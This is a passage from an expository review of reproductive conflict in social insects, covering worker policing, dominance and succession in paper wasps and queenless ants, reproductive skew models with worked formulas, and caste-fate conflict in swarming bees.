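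The figures from queenless colonies match the theory better in direction than in size. Ratnieks and Wenseleers compare the honeybee's roughly 40 per cent with a predicted 54 per cent, but that prediction is for colonies with a queen. A queenless colony rears only males, so a worker that lays no longer reduces the number of young queens, and the predicted share of laying workers rises to 1 − *r*. This gives 25 per cent for the paper wasp, which fits the observed figure very well, but 49 per cent for the common wasp and 70 per cent for the honeybee, both well above the observed figures. The honeybee count also comes from 31 days after the queen's removal, when laying was at its peak.

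### Is honeybee policing strict enough?

The honeybee has the fewest laying workers of the ten species, but its figures are the hardest to reconcile with the model. A worker-laid egg survives about 1.6 per cent as often as a queen-laid one. For laying to be unprofitable, this would have to be about 0.16 per cent. If *P* is 98.4 per cent, the equation predicts that about 49 per cent of honeybee workers should lay, almost as many as with no policing.

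The measurement may be slightly wrong, which would matter a great deal so close to the threshold. One of the honeybee estimates depends on just three surviving worker-laid eggs. Laying may also carry a greater penalty than the model assumes. Honeybee workers sometimes attack nestmates with developing ovaries, and Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues left these attacks out, noting that their model might therefore predict too many layers. (Physical attacks matter much more in some ants and wasps.) But the gap is tenfold, and in this model, egg-eating at the measured rate explains the honeybee's restraint hardly any better than relatedness alone does.

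Honeybee workers are also less restrained than the figure of 0.07 per cent suggests. Across nine studies of colonies with naturally mated queens, an average of 6 to 43 per cent of workers had partly developed ovaries. That is similar to the share in other social bees and wasps, including some in which many more workers lay. If these workers are preparing for the loss of the queen, policing deters them from laying but not from getting ready to lay. The preparation seems to take away from other work, since colonies with more such workers forage less.

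### Restraint without foresight

The word "deterrence" may suggest a worker who holds back because she expects her eggs to be eaten. But acquiescence evolves over generations, so a worker may abstain without ever having laid an egg or seen another worker's egg destroyed. (The same reasoning applies to larvae that could try to become queens.)

Egg-eating is not punishment in the usual biological sense. The review *Punishment* uses Clutton-Brock and Parker's definition, in which the punisher accepts a temporary loss to harm a cheat and benefits because the cheat later cooperates better with it. A worker whose egg is eaten may simply lay another, and she need not know who ate the first. The worker that ate it benefits even if the layer never changes her behaviour.

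Deterrence is also hard to test by experiment because it works slowly. If researchers stopped policing in a queenright colony for a few weeks, workers might still abstain because policing had destroyed their ancestors' eggs, so their failure to lay would not show that policing had been unimportant.

### Other explanations for the correlation

The comparison covers only ten species, nine of them wasps from one family, and some of the estimates are rough. Ratnieks and Wenseleers put the share of paper wasp workers with active ovaries in queenright colonies at 32 per cent, while Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues had put it at 14 per cent two years earlier. The paper wasp is the most extreme point on the graph, but the pattern does not depend on it. Even 14 per cent would be the highest share of the ten, and the four species with the most effective policing have the four lowest shares of laying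 workers.

Causation could also run the other way in such a correlation. Police may find nearly every worker-laid egg because there are so few. Trials in which researchers add the eggs themselves reduce this problem, since the number of eggs then depends less on how many workers lay.

A third factor, such as colony size, might drive both policing and restraint. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* reports that, across the ants, larger colonies favoured the loss of workers' capacity to reproduce, and that this loss in turn favoured larger colonies. But in the equilibrium model, a larger colony by itself should have more laying workers, because each competes less with the queen. To favour restraint, colony size would need to act through policing or through something the model omits. Such omissions can matter. When Wenseleers, Helantera and colleagues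 (2013) added the effects of worker laying on the sex ratio and on colony growth in *Towards greater realism in inclusive fitness models*, their models gave vastly different outcomes for species with the same relatedness, and data from eight species of stingless bee supported one of these models.

The comparison with queenless colonies has a different weakness, because losing the queen removes her pheromones as well as the policing. If the honeybee queen's pheromone suppresses workers against their interests, its loss alone could explain the jump from 0.07 to 36.4 per cent. If the pheromone is an honest signal, the two explanations are compatible, since selection favours abstaining because of policing and workers use the pheromone to judge when to abstain. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues take this second view.

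The other species give some reason to think policing matters too. In the four with a *P* of 98 per cent or more, the share of workers with active ovaries was at least four times as high in queenless colonies as in colonies with a queen. In the remaining six it was at most slightly more than double, and in two of them, the Norwegian and Saxon wasps, it hardly differed. If losing the queen's scent were enough to activate workers' ovaries, the share should have risen in all ten. The equilibrium model does not explain those two wasps either, because it predicts that more workers will lay after a queen is lost even where nobody polices. Some of these percentages come from only 80 to 200 workers, and the best-policed species might also have the most powerful queen pheromones.

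### Are cheating and punishment rare?

In a 2016 review of animal societies, the biologists Christina Riehl and Megan Frederickson made a broader objection, arguing that both cheating and punishment are probably rarer than biologists often suppose. An uncooperative individual counts as a successful cheat only if it leaves more descendants than cooperators do, and in most of the cases they examined it left fewer. Where cheats did leave more, their advantage often shrank as they became common, which limited their spread. Riehl and Frederickson also questioned whether behaviour that looks punitive evolved to limit cheating.

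Evidence from mammals gives their view some support. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* reports that females sharing a nest did not punish partners that contributed less, and notes that few studies of shared care have shown that punishment stabilises cooperation. Ratnieks and Wenseleers mention a solitary digger wasp that ate an intruder's egg, so egg-eating may well be older than insect societies. Moore and Liebig suggest that Florida carpenter ants destroy worker-laid eggs because the eggs are unfamiliar, which also raises doubt about whether policing evolved to deter laying. Neither case rules out deterrence, since a habit that evolved for another reason could still make laying not worthwhile.

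Rare punishment is weak evidence against deterrence. Cant (2010) observes in *The role of threats in animal cooperation* that threats of punishment strongly influence human behaviour although people seldom have to carry them out, and that hidden threats seem to limit selfishness in some animals but not in others. If policing works, few workers will lay and those that do will have few surviving sons, but the same would be true if laying had never benefited workers. Distinguishing these explanations requires workers whose eggs escape policing. In anarchic honeybee colonies, where the queen is present but many worker-laid eggs survive, workers do have many sons.

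The equilibrium model already includes Riehl and Frederickson's point that cheats limit their own success. Without policing, laying spreads only until it benefits a worker no more than working does. In a honeybee colony, however, about half the workers would be laying by then.

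## How do paper wasps and queenless ants keep a breeder in place by force?

Paper wasps and queenless ants attack the rival breeder herself, whereas honeybee workers destroy one another's eggs and mostly leave the layers unharmed. More is at stake than in honeybees because helpers in these groups can mate, so a rival who wins can produce the colony's daughters as well as its sons. A helper is physically able to breed, but her nestmates may stop her, and she may also do better by waiting.

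### Why force suits small colonies

A dominant female can threaten only the nestmates she meets. In a colony of 80 ants, she could spend a minute with every other ant in under an hour and a half. A honeybee queen with 35,000 workers would need more than three weeks without rest to do the same.

Helpers in large colonies also have less reason to fight. One of five wasps on a nest has a fair chance of outliving the others and inheriting the nest, but one of 35,000 bees would have almost none, even if she could mate. Oliveira and Holldobler (1990) found rank orders among workers of the ant *Pachycondyla apicalis*, whose queens and workers differ little. They noted that in species where queens and workers are very different, queens usually rely on pheromones rather than open aggression.

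### Rank among founding wasps

Mated females of the European paper wasp, *Polistes dominula* (*P. dominulus* in older papers), leave their winter shelters in spring and start nests, either alone or in small groups. *Novel Insights into the Ontogeny of Nestmate Recognition in Polistes Social Wasps* describes how the females in a group, called foundresses, form a linear hierarchy, in which the top female dominates all the others, the second dominates all but the first, and so on. They lunge at, bite, chew and climb on one another. The dominant wasp stays on the nest and lays most of the eggs, while the others forage.

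The paper wasp queen also eats her subordinates' eggs and lays her own in the emptied cells. Researchers can use her readiness to refill cells to identify her. *Self-organization of plasticity and specialization in a primitively social insect* identified queens of the tropical species *P. canadensis* partly by removing an egg and seeing which wasp replaced it.

Whether the fights decide the order is less clear. In another species, *P. carolina*, the dominant female on most nests is the one that arrived first, not the largest. Arrival order is a stable rule because no newcomer can change it. But some fighting continues throughout the founding period, so the wasps do not follow the rule absolutely. In *P. dominula*, wasps near the top of the hierarchy are the most aggressive, and aggression increases later in the season, when less time remains to inherit the nest. This suggests they are fighting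 partly over who will breed next.

### Who takes over the nest

When a queen of the North American wasp *P. annularis* disappeared, the second-ranked female replaced her within three hours, according to *Queen Succession in the Social Wasp, Polistes annularis* (1987). A foundress always took over if one was still present, and workers showed no sign of contesting this.

Later in the season, workers may be the only candidates to replace a queen. *The molecular basis of socially mediated phenotypic plasticity* describes a removal experiment on 72 *P. dominula* colonies. Researchers removed the subordinate foundresses, waited until at least four workers had emerged, and filmed each nest for three days. They then removed the queen from some nests, carried out a sham removal on the rest, and filmed for another three or 12 days. They used each wasp's ovaries and her record in dominance encounters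 to calculate a "queenness" score, where one matched an undisturbed queen and zero an undisturbed worker. The data covered 330 wasps from nests that had lost their queen, 220 workers from control nests and 54 queens.

*Queen succession conflict in the paper wasp Polistes dominula* (Taylor, Cini and colleagues, 2020) used queen removals to find out who succeeds. Age strongly predicted succession, and only the oldest wasps changed their behaviour when the queen disappeared, so younger workers apparently did not join a general struggle. An earlier experiment, *The cost of queen loss in the social wasp Polistes dominulus*, also found limited disruption. Two and 11 days after losing their queen, colonies showed more chewing and climbing than controls, but not more lunging or biting, which are far more common.

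Losing the queen set off a violent struggle among wasps in Panama, according to a new analysis of behavioural records reported by Neuroscience News. Some workers fought while others avoided the conflict, foraged and fed the brood. Nautilus adds that neither age nor sexual development distinguished these "compensators" from the fighters. The researchers think the compensators made a strategic choice that benefited them, but are not sure why those particular wasps stayed out. Seirian Sumner, the senior author, argues that a society can survive a violent succession if other members make up for the harm it causes.

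### Why a wasp waits her turn

Many subordinate foundresses in *P. dominula* are unrelated to the dominant female. Their relatedness to her, *r*, is zero, so under Hamilton's rule they gain nothing by helping her, however many extra offspring she rears. They also lay almost none of the eggs while she is alive, and they survive for only one breeding season.

Subordinate wasps may still inherit the nest, because groups are small and queens often die. Suppose a wasp could expect four offspring if she nested alone and 20 if she inherited an established nest. A one-in-five chance of inheriting would then give her the same expected number of offspring as leaving. In *Nest Inheritance Is the Missing Source of Direct Fitness*, Leadbeater, Carruthers and colleagues (2011) found that subordinates produced more offspring of their own than lone breeders did, mostly after inheriting. This is good evidence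 that joining a group can be worthwhile without any benefit to relatives, although wasps that nest alone may differ in other ways from those that join.

The chance of inheriting the nest explains why an unrelated wasp stays better than it explains her work, because she could save her energy and wait. *Unrelated Helpers in a Primitively Eusocial Wasp* considers the possibility that wasps cannot tell which group members are their relatives. If so, an unrelated wasp might work because she follows a rule that benefits the average subordinate. She may also gain directly, since some of the brood she feeds will become her workers if she inherits.

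### Becoming the breeder in a queenless ant

Roughly 100 ant species have lost the queen caste. Their females all have the same body form, and a worker who mates and lays eggs, called a gamergate, takes the queen's place.

Colonies of the Brazilian ant *Dinoponera quadriceps* have about 80 workers and normally one gamergate, who holds the top, or alpha, rank. The few high-ranking workers just below her do little work. If she dies, one of them, usually the second-ranked beta, replaces her. Over about six weeks, the new alpha mates with a single unrelated male and fully activates her ovaries. *The role of juvenile hormone in regulating reproductive physiology and dominance* describes how an alpha restrains the high-ranking workers with ritualised aggression, such as boxing and blocking with the antennae.

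A worker near the top of the hierarchy gains a chance to breed, but she is idle, so the colony loses her labour. One idle ant is about 7 per cent of a colony of 14 and just over 1 per cent of a colony of 78. Larger colonies should therefore support more ants waiting to breed. Monnin, Ratnieks and Brandão (2003), in *Reproductive conflict in animal societies*, tested this in three *Dinoponera* species with median colony sizes of 14, 41 and 78 workers. Their models predicted hierarchies of two, three and four workers, and they found one, three and three. The agreement is fair, but the test covered only three species, and it was hard to decide where each hierarchy ended.

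### How an alpha turns other workers against a challenger

A high-ranking worker sometimes challenges the alpha instead of waiting for her to die. Monnin, Ratnieks and Jones (2002), in *Pretender punishment induced by chemical signalling in a queenless ant*, describe how the two ants fight briefly and chase each other through the nest, jostling workers and trampling brood. Between chases, the alpha may approach from behind or the side, rub her sting against the challenger without inserting it, and run away. This smears the challenger with secretion from the alpha's Dufour's gland, which empties through the sting.

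Low-ranking workers then often seize the challenger. Between one and six of them hold her by her appendages, taking turns for up to three or four days. She usually loses her high rank, and occasionally they kill her. It is unclear why being held makes an ant lose rank, but it may be a combination of stress and being unable to perform dominance behaviour.

To test whether the secretion triggers the attack, Monnin and colleagues dissected glands from nine gamergates, 11 betas and 16 low-ranking workers. In each trial, they chilled a beta from another colony for a few minutes to keep her still, smeared her with half a gland, returned her to her nest and filmed her for 30 minutes. Gamergate glands led workers to immobilise betas significantly more often, and for longer, than the other glands. Betas lost their high rank in four of nine trials with gamergate glands, and in two of 27 trials with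 the others.

All the glands came from foreign colonies, so an unfamiliar colony odour cannot explain the difference. However, the researchers used some betas in as many as eight trials, so the evidence is weaker than if they had used 36 separate ants. They also applied the gland's whole contents, so the experiment does not show which compounds matter. Gamergate glands contained about three times as much hydrocarbon as those of low-ranking workers, in a different mixture, and betas had an intermediate mixture.

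### Why the other workers back her

The low-ranking workers physically defend the alpha, and relatedness may explain why. The table is for the case where the alpha is their mother and has mated once.

| Ant | Average relatedness to the alpha's offspring | Relatedness to the challenger's offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Low-ranking worker | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Challenger | 0.5 | 0.5 |

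The 0.5 for workers is an average over sisters and brothers. A low-ranking worker would lose by rearing a sister's offspring instead of her mother's, because she is less related to them. The challenger is no more related to her own offspring than to her mother's, so she gains nothing directly by replacing her mother. She challenges because another high-ranking worker might otherwise take over first, leaving her to rear a sister's offspring.

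An alpha who has only recently taken over may be the workers' sister rather than their mother. The workers are then at least as closely related to her offspring as to a challenger's. Any change of breeder also harms them, because the new alpha takes about six weeks to become fully fertile and the old one, who makes up about 1 per cent of the workforce, dies when overthrown.

In queenless ants, workers sometimes withdraw this support and immobilise the gamergate instead, which helps a rival replace her. Whether they do so depends on her age. The breeder's position therefore depends partly on whether her nestmates still benefit from keeping her.

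A chemical that directs workers' attacks could also be used against the workers' interests. Queens of the ant *Leptothorax gredleri* take over other colonies by smearing the resident queen with Dufour's gland secretion, which makes her own workers attack her. Those workers lose by responding, unlike *D. quadriceps* workers, who gain. To explain why a *D. quadriceps* challenger does not smear the alpha, Monnin and colleagues suggest that only a fully fertile ant may be able to make the signal. Alternatively, if challengers could fake the signal, workers would do better to ignore it, and it would stop working.

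Monnin and colleagues call this perhaps the clearest demonstration of punishment in an animal society. It fits the term better than egg-eating does, because it harms the challenger herself and usually ends her chance of breeding. It can work even if she learns nothing from it, since an ant that has lost her high rank is no longer in line to replace the alpha.

### Contests and reversals in the jumping ant

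The Indian jumping ant, *Harpegnathos saltator*, still has queens. When a colony's queen dies, workers duel with their antennae, and several winners replace her as reproductive workers, called gamergates.

In *Caste Transition and Reversion in Harpegnathos saltator Ant Colonies*, Opachaloemphan, Carmona-Aldana and Yan (2023) describe how to turn workers into egg-laying gamergates in the laboratory. They put 30 young workers of similar age in a nest without a breeder. Duels usually begin within three to seven days, and the duelling ants start to lay eggs about a week later. When a dominant ant meets another worker, she stands tall and the other crouches. Three to six of the 30 normally become gamergates, and the change takes about three months.

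Once a colony has established breeders, workers attack other workers that begin to activate their ovaries. Unlike in *D. quadriceps*, the gamergates do not trigger these attacks. An additional breeder does not overthrow the existing ones, but she does less work, so low-ranking workers probably benefit from limiting the number of breeders.

The attackers seem to respond to odour rather than to the ovaries. In *Insulin signaling in the long-lived reproductive caste of ants*, Yan, Opachaloemphan and colleagues (2022) injected workers with the ant's own form of insulin. In queenless colonies, treated workers had an average of 3.2 developing egg chambers in each ovary tube, compared with 1.9 in controls, but were no more likely to duel. In colonies with established breeders, workers did not attack the injected ants even though their ovaries developed. Insulin apparently started egg production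 without the accompanying change in surface hydrocarbons that normally lets workers detect a would-be breeder.

Attacks can also help turn an established gamergate back into a worker. According to Ratnieks and Wenseleers, aggression can make the ovaries of laying workers regress in some ants of this group. In the laboratory, researchers isolate a gamergate for four weeks and then move her to a stable colony with its own breeders, where workers attack her. They rarely attack non-breeding workers moved from the same source colony. Two months later, the former gamergate has stopped laying and forages. Yan and colleagues found that each ovary tube contained four to six egg chambers in gamergates, including mature eggs, but no more than two in these "revertants", all immature. Egg-laying already fades during isolation, so the attacks are not the only cause.

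*Reversible plasticity in brain size, behaviour and physiology characterizes caste transitions* (2021) reports that gamergates had brains 19 per cent smaller than those of foragers. Six to eight weeks after gamergates became non-reproductive again, their brain volume, behaviour, venom production and surface chemicals had shifted back towards those of foragers.

Lifespan follows the same pattern. Ordinary workers lived for a median of 217 days, compared with about 1,100 for gamergates in an earlier study. Revertants lived for 188 days and the workers around them for 184. Both groups had shorter lives than ordinary workers, possibly because the attacks stressed the whole colony.

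The long life of gamergates is surprising because egg production requires more insulin, and high insulin activity shortens life in most animals. Yan and colleagues found that one branch of the insulin pathway, which promotes egg development, was about four times as active in gamergates' fat body (an organ similar to the liver) as in workers'. Another branch, whose suppression lengthens life in other species, was about half as active. The developing ovary makes a protein that blocks insulin and may suppress this second branch, though it is unclear how the first stays active. The drug and insulin experiments support the pathway's role in egg production, but the evidence linking it to lifespan comes mainly from comparisons between castes and from other animals.

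## How is breeding shared when a colony has several queens?

Many ant colonies have several queens for all or part of the colony's life, and some ant and wasp queens found nests together. One of these females may lay nearly all the eggs, as a dominant paper wasp does, or several may have similar numbers of offspring. Reproductive skew is high when one female does most of the breeding and low when the shares are nearly equal.

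*Using social parasitism to test reproductive skew models* (Green, Cant and Field, 2014) uses the most productive female's share of the offspring as a simple index of how unequally breeding is divided. In a pair, this share ranges from 50 to 100 per cent. The index works less well for comparing groups of different sizes, because a top share of 50 per cent means equality between two queens but marked inequality among ten.

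### The least a subordinate should accept

A dominant female who can drive others out and decide who lays can still benefit from sharing, because a subordinate adds to the nest's output and may do better by leaving if she gets too little of the breeding. In the concession model, the dominant gives up just enough breeding to make staying worthwhile for the subordinate. Reeve and Keller derive this amount from Hamilton's rule in *Tests of Reproductive-Skew Models in Social Insects* (2001).

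Let the dominant's output alone be one, the subordinate's output alone *x*, and the output of the pair *g*. If the subordinate's share is *s*, she has *sg* offspring and the dominant has (1 − *s*)*g*. The two females are related by *r*, so the subordinate counts each of the dominant's offspring as *r* of her own. She should stay if

*sg* + *r*(1 − *s*)*g* ≥ *x* + *r*

The right-hand side is what she gets by leaving: *x* offspring of her own, plus the dominant's single unit of output weighted by *r*. Solving for her share gives

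*s* ≥ [*x* − *r*(*g* − 1)]/[*g*(1 − *r*)]

Suppose that the pair produces twice as much as a lone dominant (*g* = 2), and that the subordinate alone would produce half as much as a lone dominant would (*x* = 0.5). An unrelated subordinate then needs 25 per cent of the breeding, which gives her as many offspring as she would have had alone. With a relatedness of 0.25 she needs about 17 per cent. With a relatedness of 0.5 she needs nothing, because helping her relative rear extra offspring fully makes up for having none of her own.

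The dominant also has a choice, and giving up the minimum share benefits her only if *g* is greater than 1 + *x*, meaning that the two females produce more together than they would separately. This condition does not depend on relatedness. In the example, the pair produces 2 and the females would produce 1.5 in total if separate, so the group forms.

### The most a subordinate can take

The restraint model reverses the control over breeding. The subordinate decides how much she lays, but the dominant can still evict her, so she should stop just short of the point at which the dominant would do better alone. The same reasoning, applied to the dominant's decision, sets the limit at

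[(*g* − 1) − *rx*]/[*g*(1 − *r*)]

For the pair in the example, the two models give very different shares.

| Relatedness | Subordinate's share, concession model | Subordinate's share, restraint model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 75% |

In the concession model, relatedness raises skew because a related subordinate will stay for a smaller share of the breeding. In the restraint model, a related dominant tolerates more breeding by the subordinate, so relatedness increases the subordinate's share until she has more offspring than the dominant.

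In the tug-of-war model, neither female has full control. Each puts effort into increasing her share of the breeding, for instance by fighting or eating eggs, which leaves less effort for raising the brood. The split depends on how strong the competitors are. It must fall between the two limits in the table for the group to stay together. Within those limits, neither the pair's output nor the subordinate's prospects elsewhere should affect it. Reeve and Keller's predictions for skew are as follows.

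| If this increases | Concession | Restraint | Tug-of-war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | Higher skew | Lower skew | No change, or lower skew |
| Output of the pair | Higher skew | Lower skew | No change |
| Subordinate's prospects alone | Lower skew | Higher skew | No change |

### Why tests have seldom separated the models

Early field data from the North American paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus* seemed to settle the matter in favour of the concession model. In 24 nests with several foundresses, skew was higher among full sisters than among cousins, and higher on larger nests, as the model predicts. The subordinate's share of reproduction also fell sevenfold between the early and late brood, to about 7 per cent. Reeve and Keller explain this drop by arguing that her chances of nesting alone had worsened, since a nest started late in the season would probably fail before its first workers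 emerged.

In another paper wasp, *P. bellicosus*, by contrast, skew had no consistent positive link with relatedness, and foundresses fought more where skew was low, which looks like a tug-of-war. Reeve and Keller replied that most *P. bellicosus* groups were probably close to the size at which another member adds nothing, and that a version of the concession model for larger groups allows for this pattern. They proposed a fair test, removing some foundresses to see whether the rest become more aggressive. Still, a theory that can explain the results from both wasps after the fact is hard to refute with field correlations.

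Green and colleagues cite three studies of wasps and bees in which reproductive skew rose with relatedness, and seven that found no correlation. Those seven may support the tug-of-war model, but several had small samples in which relatedness varied little. The concession model also predicts no correlation where a subordinate would do poorly alone, because she would then stay without any share of the breeding across a range of relatedness. Wasps may also not respond to differences in relatedness within a group. *Unrelated Helpers in a Primitively Eusocial Wasp* found that unrelated *P. dominula* helpers foraged, defended the nest and fought much as related ones did.

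A subordinate may inherit the nest, so her share of reproduction should include the offspring she can expect to have later. A wasp who lays no eggs this month may therefore still be getting a 25 per cent share, but researchers who measure parentage at one moment can easily mistake this for a complete monopoly.

Green and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using a parasite. *Polistes semenowi* is a wasp that invades *P. dominula* nests, overthrows the dominant and lays eggs for the remaining foundresses to rear. On nests without a parasite, the median relatedness between the dominant and her subordinates was 0.70. A parasite is unrelated to the subordinates and is usually the largest wasp on the nest. The concession model predicts that subordinates will get a larger share of reproduction under a parasite, while the tug-of-war model predicts a smaller one.

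The researchers compared 30 parasitised nests with 30 similar unparasitised nests nearby. The dominant laid 96 per cent of the eggs on parasitised nests and 90 per cent on the others (*p* = 0.04), which favours the tug-of-war model. Subordinates were still trying to breed. About three-quarters of them carried at least one clearly defined egg, and their ovaries were as well developed under a parasite as under a dominant of their own species.

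The difference is small and was no longer significant without one unusual nest (*p* = 0.08). Parasites also take over shortly before the first offspring emerge, when a subordinate has little time to start again. If her chance of success nesting alone were close to zero, she would need almost no share of the breeding to stay, even with an unrelated dominant. The concession model would then predict no difference rather than lower skew, but it would still not predict the increase that Green and colleagues found.

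Other species do fit the concession model. Andrade, Miranda and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Reproductive concessions between related and unrelated members promote eusociality in bees* that dominant females of the orchid bee *Euglossa melanotricha* control breeding but concede part of it to both related and unrelated subordinates. *Intracolonial genetic variation affects reproductive skew and colony productivity during colony foundation* reports that reproductive skew rose with relatedness in pairs of founding termite females. In that termite species, a female founding alone is twice as likely to die.

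Researchers have tested the restraint model least. The clearest attempt was in a mammal, the banded mongoose. Cant, Hodge and colleagues (2010), in *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)*, found that dominant females lost offspring when subordinates bred and responded by evicting groups of subordinates. But they found no evidence for the model's central claim, that the threat of eviction makes subordinates hold back from breeding.

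### Ant queens who found a nest together

After mating, queens of the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, usually dig a nest alone. *Colony co-founding in ants is an active process by queens* reports that two to five unrelated queens share a nest in 18 to 25 per cent of cases. They rear the first workers entirely from their body reserves, without foraging (*No evidence for social immunity in co-founding queen associations*). Once those workers emerge, the queens fight until only one is left.

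The concession formula gives the success a shared nest needs for this gamble to be worthwhile. Two equal, unrelated queens have *r* = 0 and *x* = 1, so each needs a share of at least 1/*g*. Each has an even chance of winning everything, so her expected share is one half, which is enough only if the joint nest is at least twice as successful as a single queen's. Four queens would need a nest four times as successful. When researchers offered groups of queens two empty chambers, they concluded that the queens actively gathered together. An earlier experiment had supported the view that co-founding is an accident of crowding, because queens showed no preference between an empty chamber and an occupied one.

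Queens who share a nest do not cooperate fully even before the fight. Holman, Dreier and d'Ettorre, in *Selfish strategies and honest signalling*, moved brood between nests and found that queens produced fewer workers when the nest already had plenty of brood, but only if a competitor was present. They seem to save their reserves for the fight and let the other queen supply the workers. As in the tug-of-war model, competition lowers the group's output, though here a queen withholds effort instead of using it to fight.

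Workers may limit this selfishness. The queens who survived carried more of certain hydrocarbons. Levels of these hydrocarbons rose as a queen matured reproductively and were also linked, less closely, to the number of workers she produced. Holman and colleagues suggest that workers use the hydrocarbons as honest cues of fertility and spare the more productive queens. If so, a queen who puts too little into producing workers risks being killed. The evidence is indirect, though, because a queen in good condition might both carry more of the hydrocarbons and fight better.

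### Related queens who share, and unrelated queens who do not lay

*Leptothorax gredleri* is a small Central European ant that nests in rotten twigs and under bark. Colonies often contain several queens, which bite one another and box with their antennae after the winter. Earlier dissections had shown that only the top-ranking queen laid eggs. The concession model would predict this high skew, because good nest sites are scarce and a subordinate queen therefore has poor prospects elsewhere.

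For *Frequent Queen Replacement and Presence of Unrelated Queens in Colonies*, Cordonnier, Bachl and colleagues (2025) dissected the queens of 33 colonies, each with two to 15 queens. Only 12 colonies had a single egg-laying queen. Fourteen had several, with as many as 11 in one colony, and seven had none.

The researchers collected the ants in March and April, when some queens may still have been competing for rank, so dissection alone could overstate how many queens shared the breeding. They also genotyped about eight workers per colony to identify their mothers. In six colonies, two to four of the queens present had produced workers. Those queens must have shared the breeding before that spring's contests, since their daughters were already adult.

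Queen replacement was more common. In 18 of the 31 colonies that the researchers could classify, several queens had produced the workers, but at most one of those queens was still there. Most replacements were relatives, often daughters of the earlier queen. A colony can therefore have only one queen laying eggs at a time and still contain the offspring of several.

The relatedness of the queens fits the concession model poorly. Queens with developed ovaries in the same nest were mostly sisters, or mothers and daughters, and unrelated laying queens lived together in only two colonies. Many nests also held unrelated queens who were not laying. Under the model, these queens should be the hardest to keep without a share of the breeding, and they are unlikely to inherit because relatives usually take over. Some may not have mated, and others may have had nowhere better to go.

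A related ant, *L. acervorum*, fits the theory better. Cordonnier and colleagues note that one queen monopolises laying where nest sites are scarce and patchy, while several may lay where sites are spread more evenly. In Spanish colonies, one queen monopolises laying. *Queen dominance and worker policing control reproduction in a threatened ant* found only one queen with fully active ovaries in each colony whose queens the researchers dissected, although other queens showed traces of earlier laying.

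Queens of another ant, *Formica fusca*, appear to adjust their egg laying directly to their relatedness to nestmate queens. Helanterä, Ozan and Sundström (2023), in *Relatedness modulates reproductive competition among queens in ant societies with multiple queens*, put queens from 15 colonies beside a glass bead coated with a nestmate queen's hydrocarbons. If the nestmate was highly fertile and closely related, the queen laid fewer eggs than a control queen from the same colony. She laid more than the control if the nestmate was highly fertile but distantly related. Close relatives therefore reduce wasteful competition, with the less fertile queen giving way, which could raise skew among relatives without threats or reproductive concessions. The test lasted only five days, and without workers the queens laid about two eggs a day instead of 20, so the effect of this adjustment on each queen's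 final share of offspring is unknown.

### Fire ants

The fire ant *Solenopsis invicta* has one form with a single queen per colony and another with two to several hundred. Walker, Lacy and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Account of the Breeding Systems of the Fire Ant*, calculated relatedness for 678 pairs of queens from the same nests in the US state of Georgia. The average was effectively zero (−0.007).

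To measure skew, the researchers reduced ten laboratory colonies to five or eight queens each and identified the mothers of thousands of pupae over at least six months. Their index of skew, which is zero when all queens have equal shares, was clearly above zero in every round of sampling. Skew was greater in the production of young queens than of workers. In the five colonies whose queens all survived the main sampling period, the most successful queen produced on average 46 per cent of the young queens, and the top two produced about three-quarters. Equal shares would have been 20 per cent per queen in a colony with five queens and 12.5 per cent in a colony with eight.

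Strong skew among unrelated queens can be consistent with the concession model, because at *r* = 0 the required share is *x*/*g*, which is tiny if a queen has little chance of succeeding alone or if the group is very productive. The leading queen tended to change from one sample to the next, which doesn't look like steady control by one dominant.

These shares come from laboratory colonies and may differ in wild colonies. The queens' lack of relatedness may also be recent, a result of the ant's invasion of North America, since nests in its native South America have fewer queens, who are more closely related.

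### What skew theory still explains

Skew theory is most convincing on why groups form and why their less successful members stay. *Reproductive skew in cooperative breeding* points out that when a nest produces more than its members would separately, even a very unequal division of the surplus can leave every member better off than she would be alone. High skew therefore does not have to drive subordinates away, and monopoly should be easier to sustain where nest sites are scarce.

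It is much less successful at predicting the actual shares. In the worked example, an unrelated subordinate could have 25 to 50 per cent without either female breaking up the group, and at a relatedness of 0.5 the range widens to 0 to 75 per cent. Something else must determine the shares within those limits, and the parasite experiment suggests that competitive strength is part of it. Attempts to combine concessions and competition in a single model have not resolved what does. *Bordered tug-of-war models are neither general nor predictive of reproductive skew* argues that one such combined strategy could not spread in a population whose members only compete or only concede.

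The models also assume that a dominant breeder decides who belongs to the group. This is plausible in a nest of five wasps, but in large ant colonies workers can kill queens. Reeve and Keller suggest treating the workers as a collective dominant, which would keep queens who add enough to the colony and remove the rest. Black garden ant colonies may work this way. The fire ant fits this model less well. In its many-queen colonies, workers kill young queens that lack a particular block of genes, and workers that carry the block do most of the killing. A queen's survival to breed therefore depends partly on whether she inherited the block, regardless of what she would have added to the colony.

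## Who decides whether a larva becomes a queen?

Fire ant workers kill young queens that are already adult. In most social bees, wasps and ants with large queens, workers intervene much earlier, through the food they give to female larvae. A larva that gets too little cannot grow into a normal queen.

Workers and larvae have different interests in whether a larva becomes a queen. Honeybees and stingless bees start new colonies by swarming, in which a queen leaves, or stays behind, with thousands of workers to support her. Suppose a colony is about to send out one swarm and has one young queen to head it, along with 10,000 female larvae. If one of those larvae also becomes a queen, she has an even chance of taking her sister's place, while the colony loses only one worker in 10,000. The larva therefore benefits from becoming a queen even though the colony does not need another one.

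### How many queens there would be without coercion

Wenseleers, Ratnieks and Billen (2003), in *Caste fate conflict in swarm-founding social Hymenoptera*, modelled how far this should go if larvae controlled their own caste. The reasoning resembles the calculation for laying workers. In a colony with *q* young queens and *w* workers, a larva that becomes a queen has roughly a 1/*q* chance of heading a given swarm. She takes that place from a sister, so she gains (1 − *r*f)/*q*, where 1 is her relatedness to herself and *r*f her relatedness to her sisters. The colony loses 1/*w* of its workforce and produces that much less of both swarms and males. This costs her (*r*f + *r*m)/*w*, where *r*m is her relatedness to the males. The share of females that become queens should rise until gain and cost are equal, at

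*q*/(*q* + *w*) = (1 − *r*f)/(1 + *r*m)

If the queen lays all the male eggs, *r*m is 0.25. If she has mated once, *r*f is 0.75 and the share is 0.25/1.25, or 20 per cent. If she has mated with ten males, *r*f falls to 0.3 and the share rises to 0.7/1.25, or 56 per cent.

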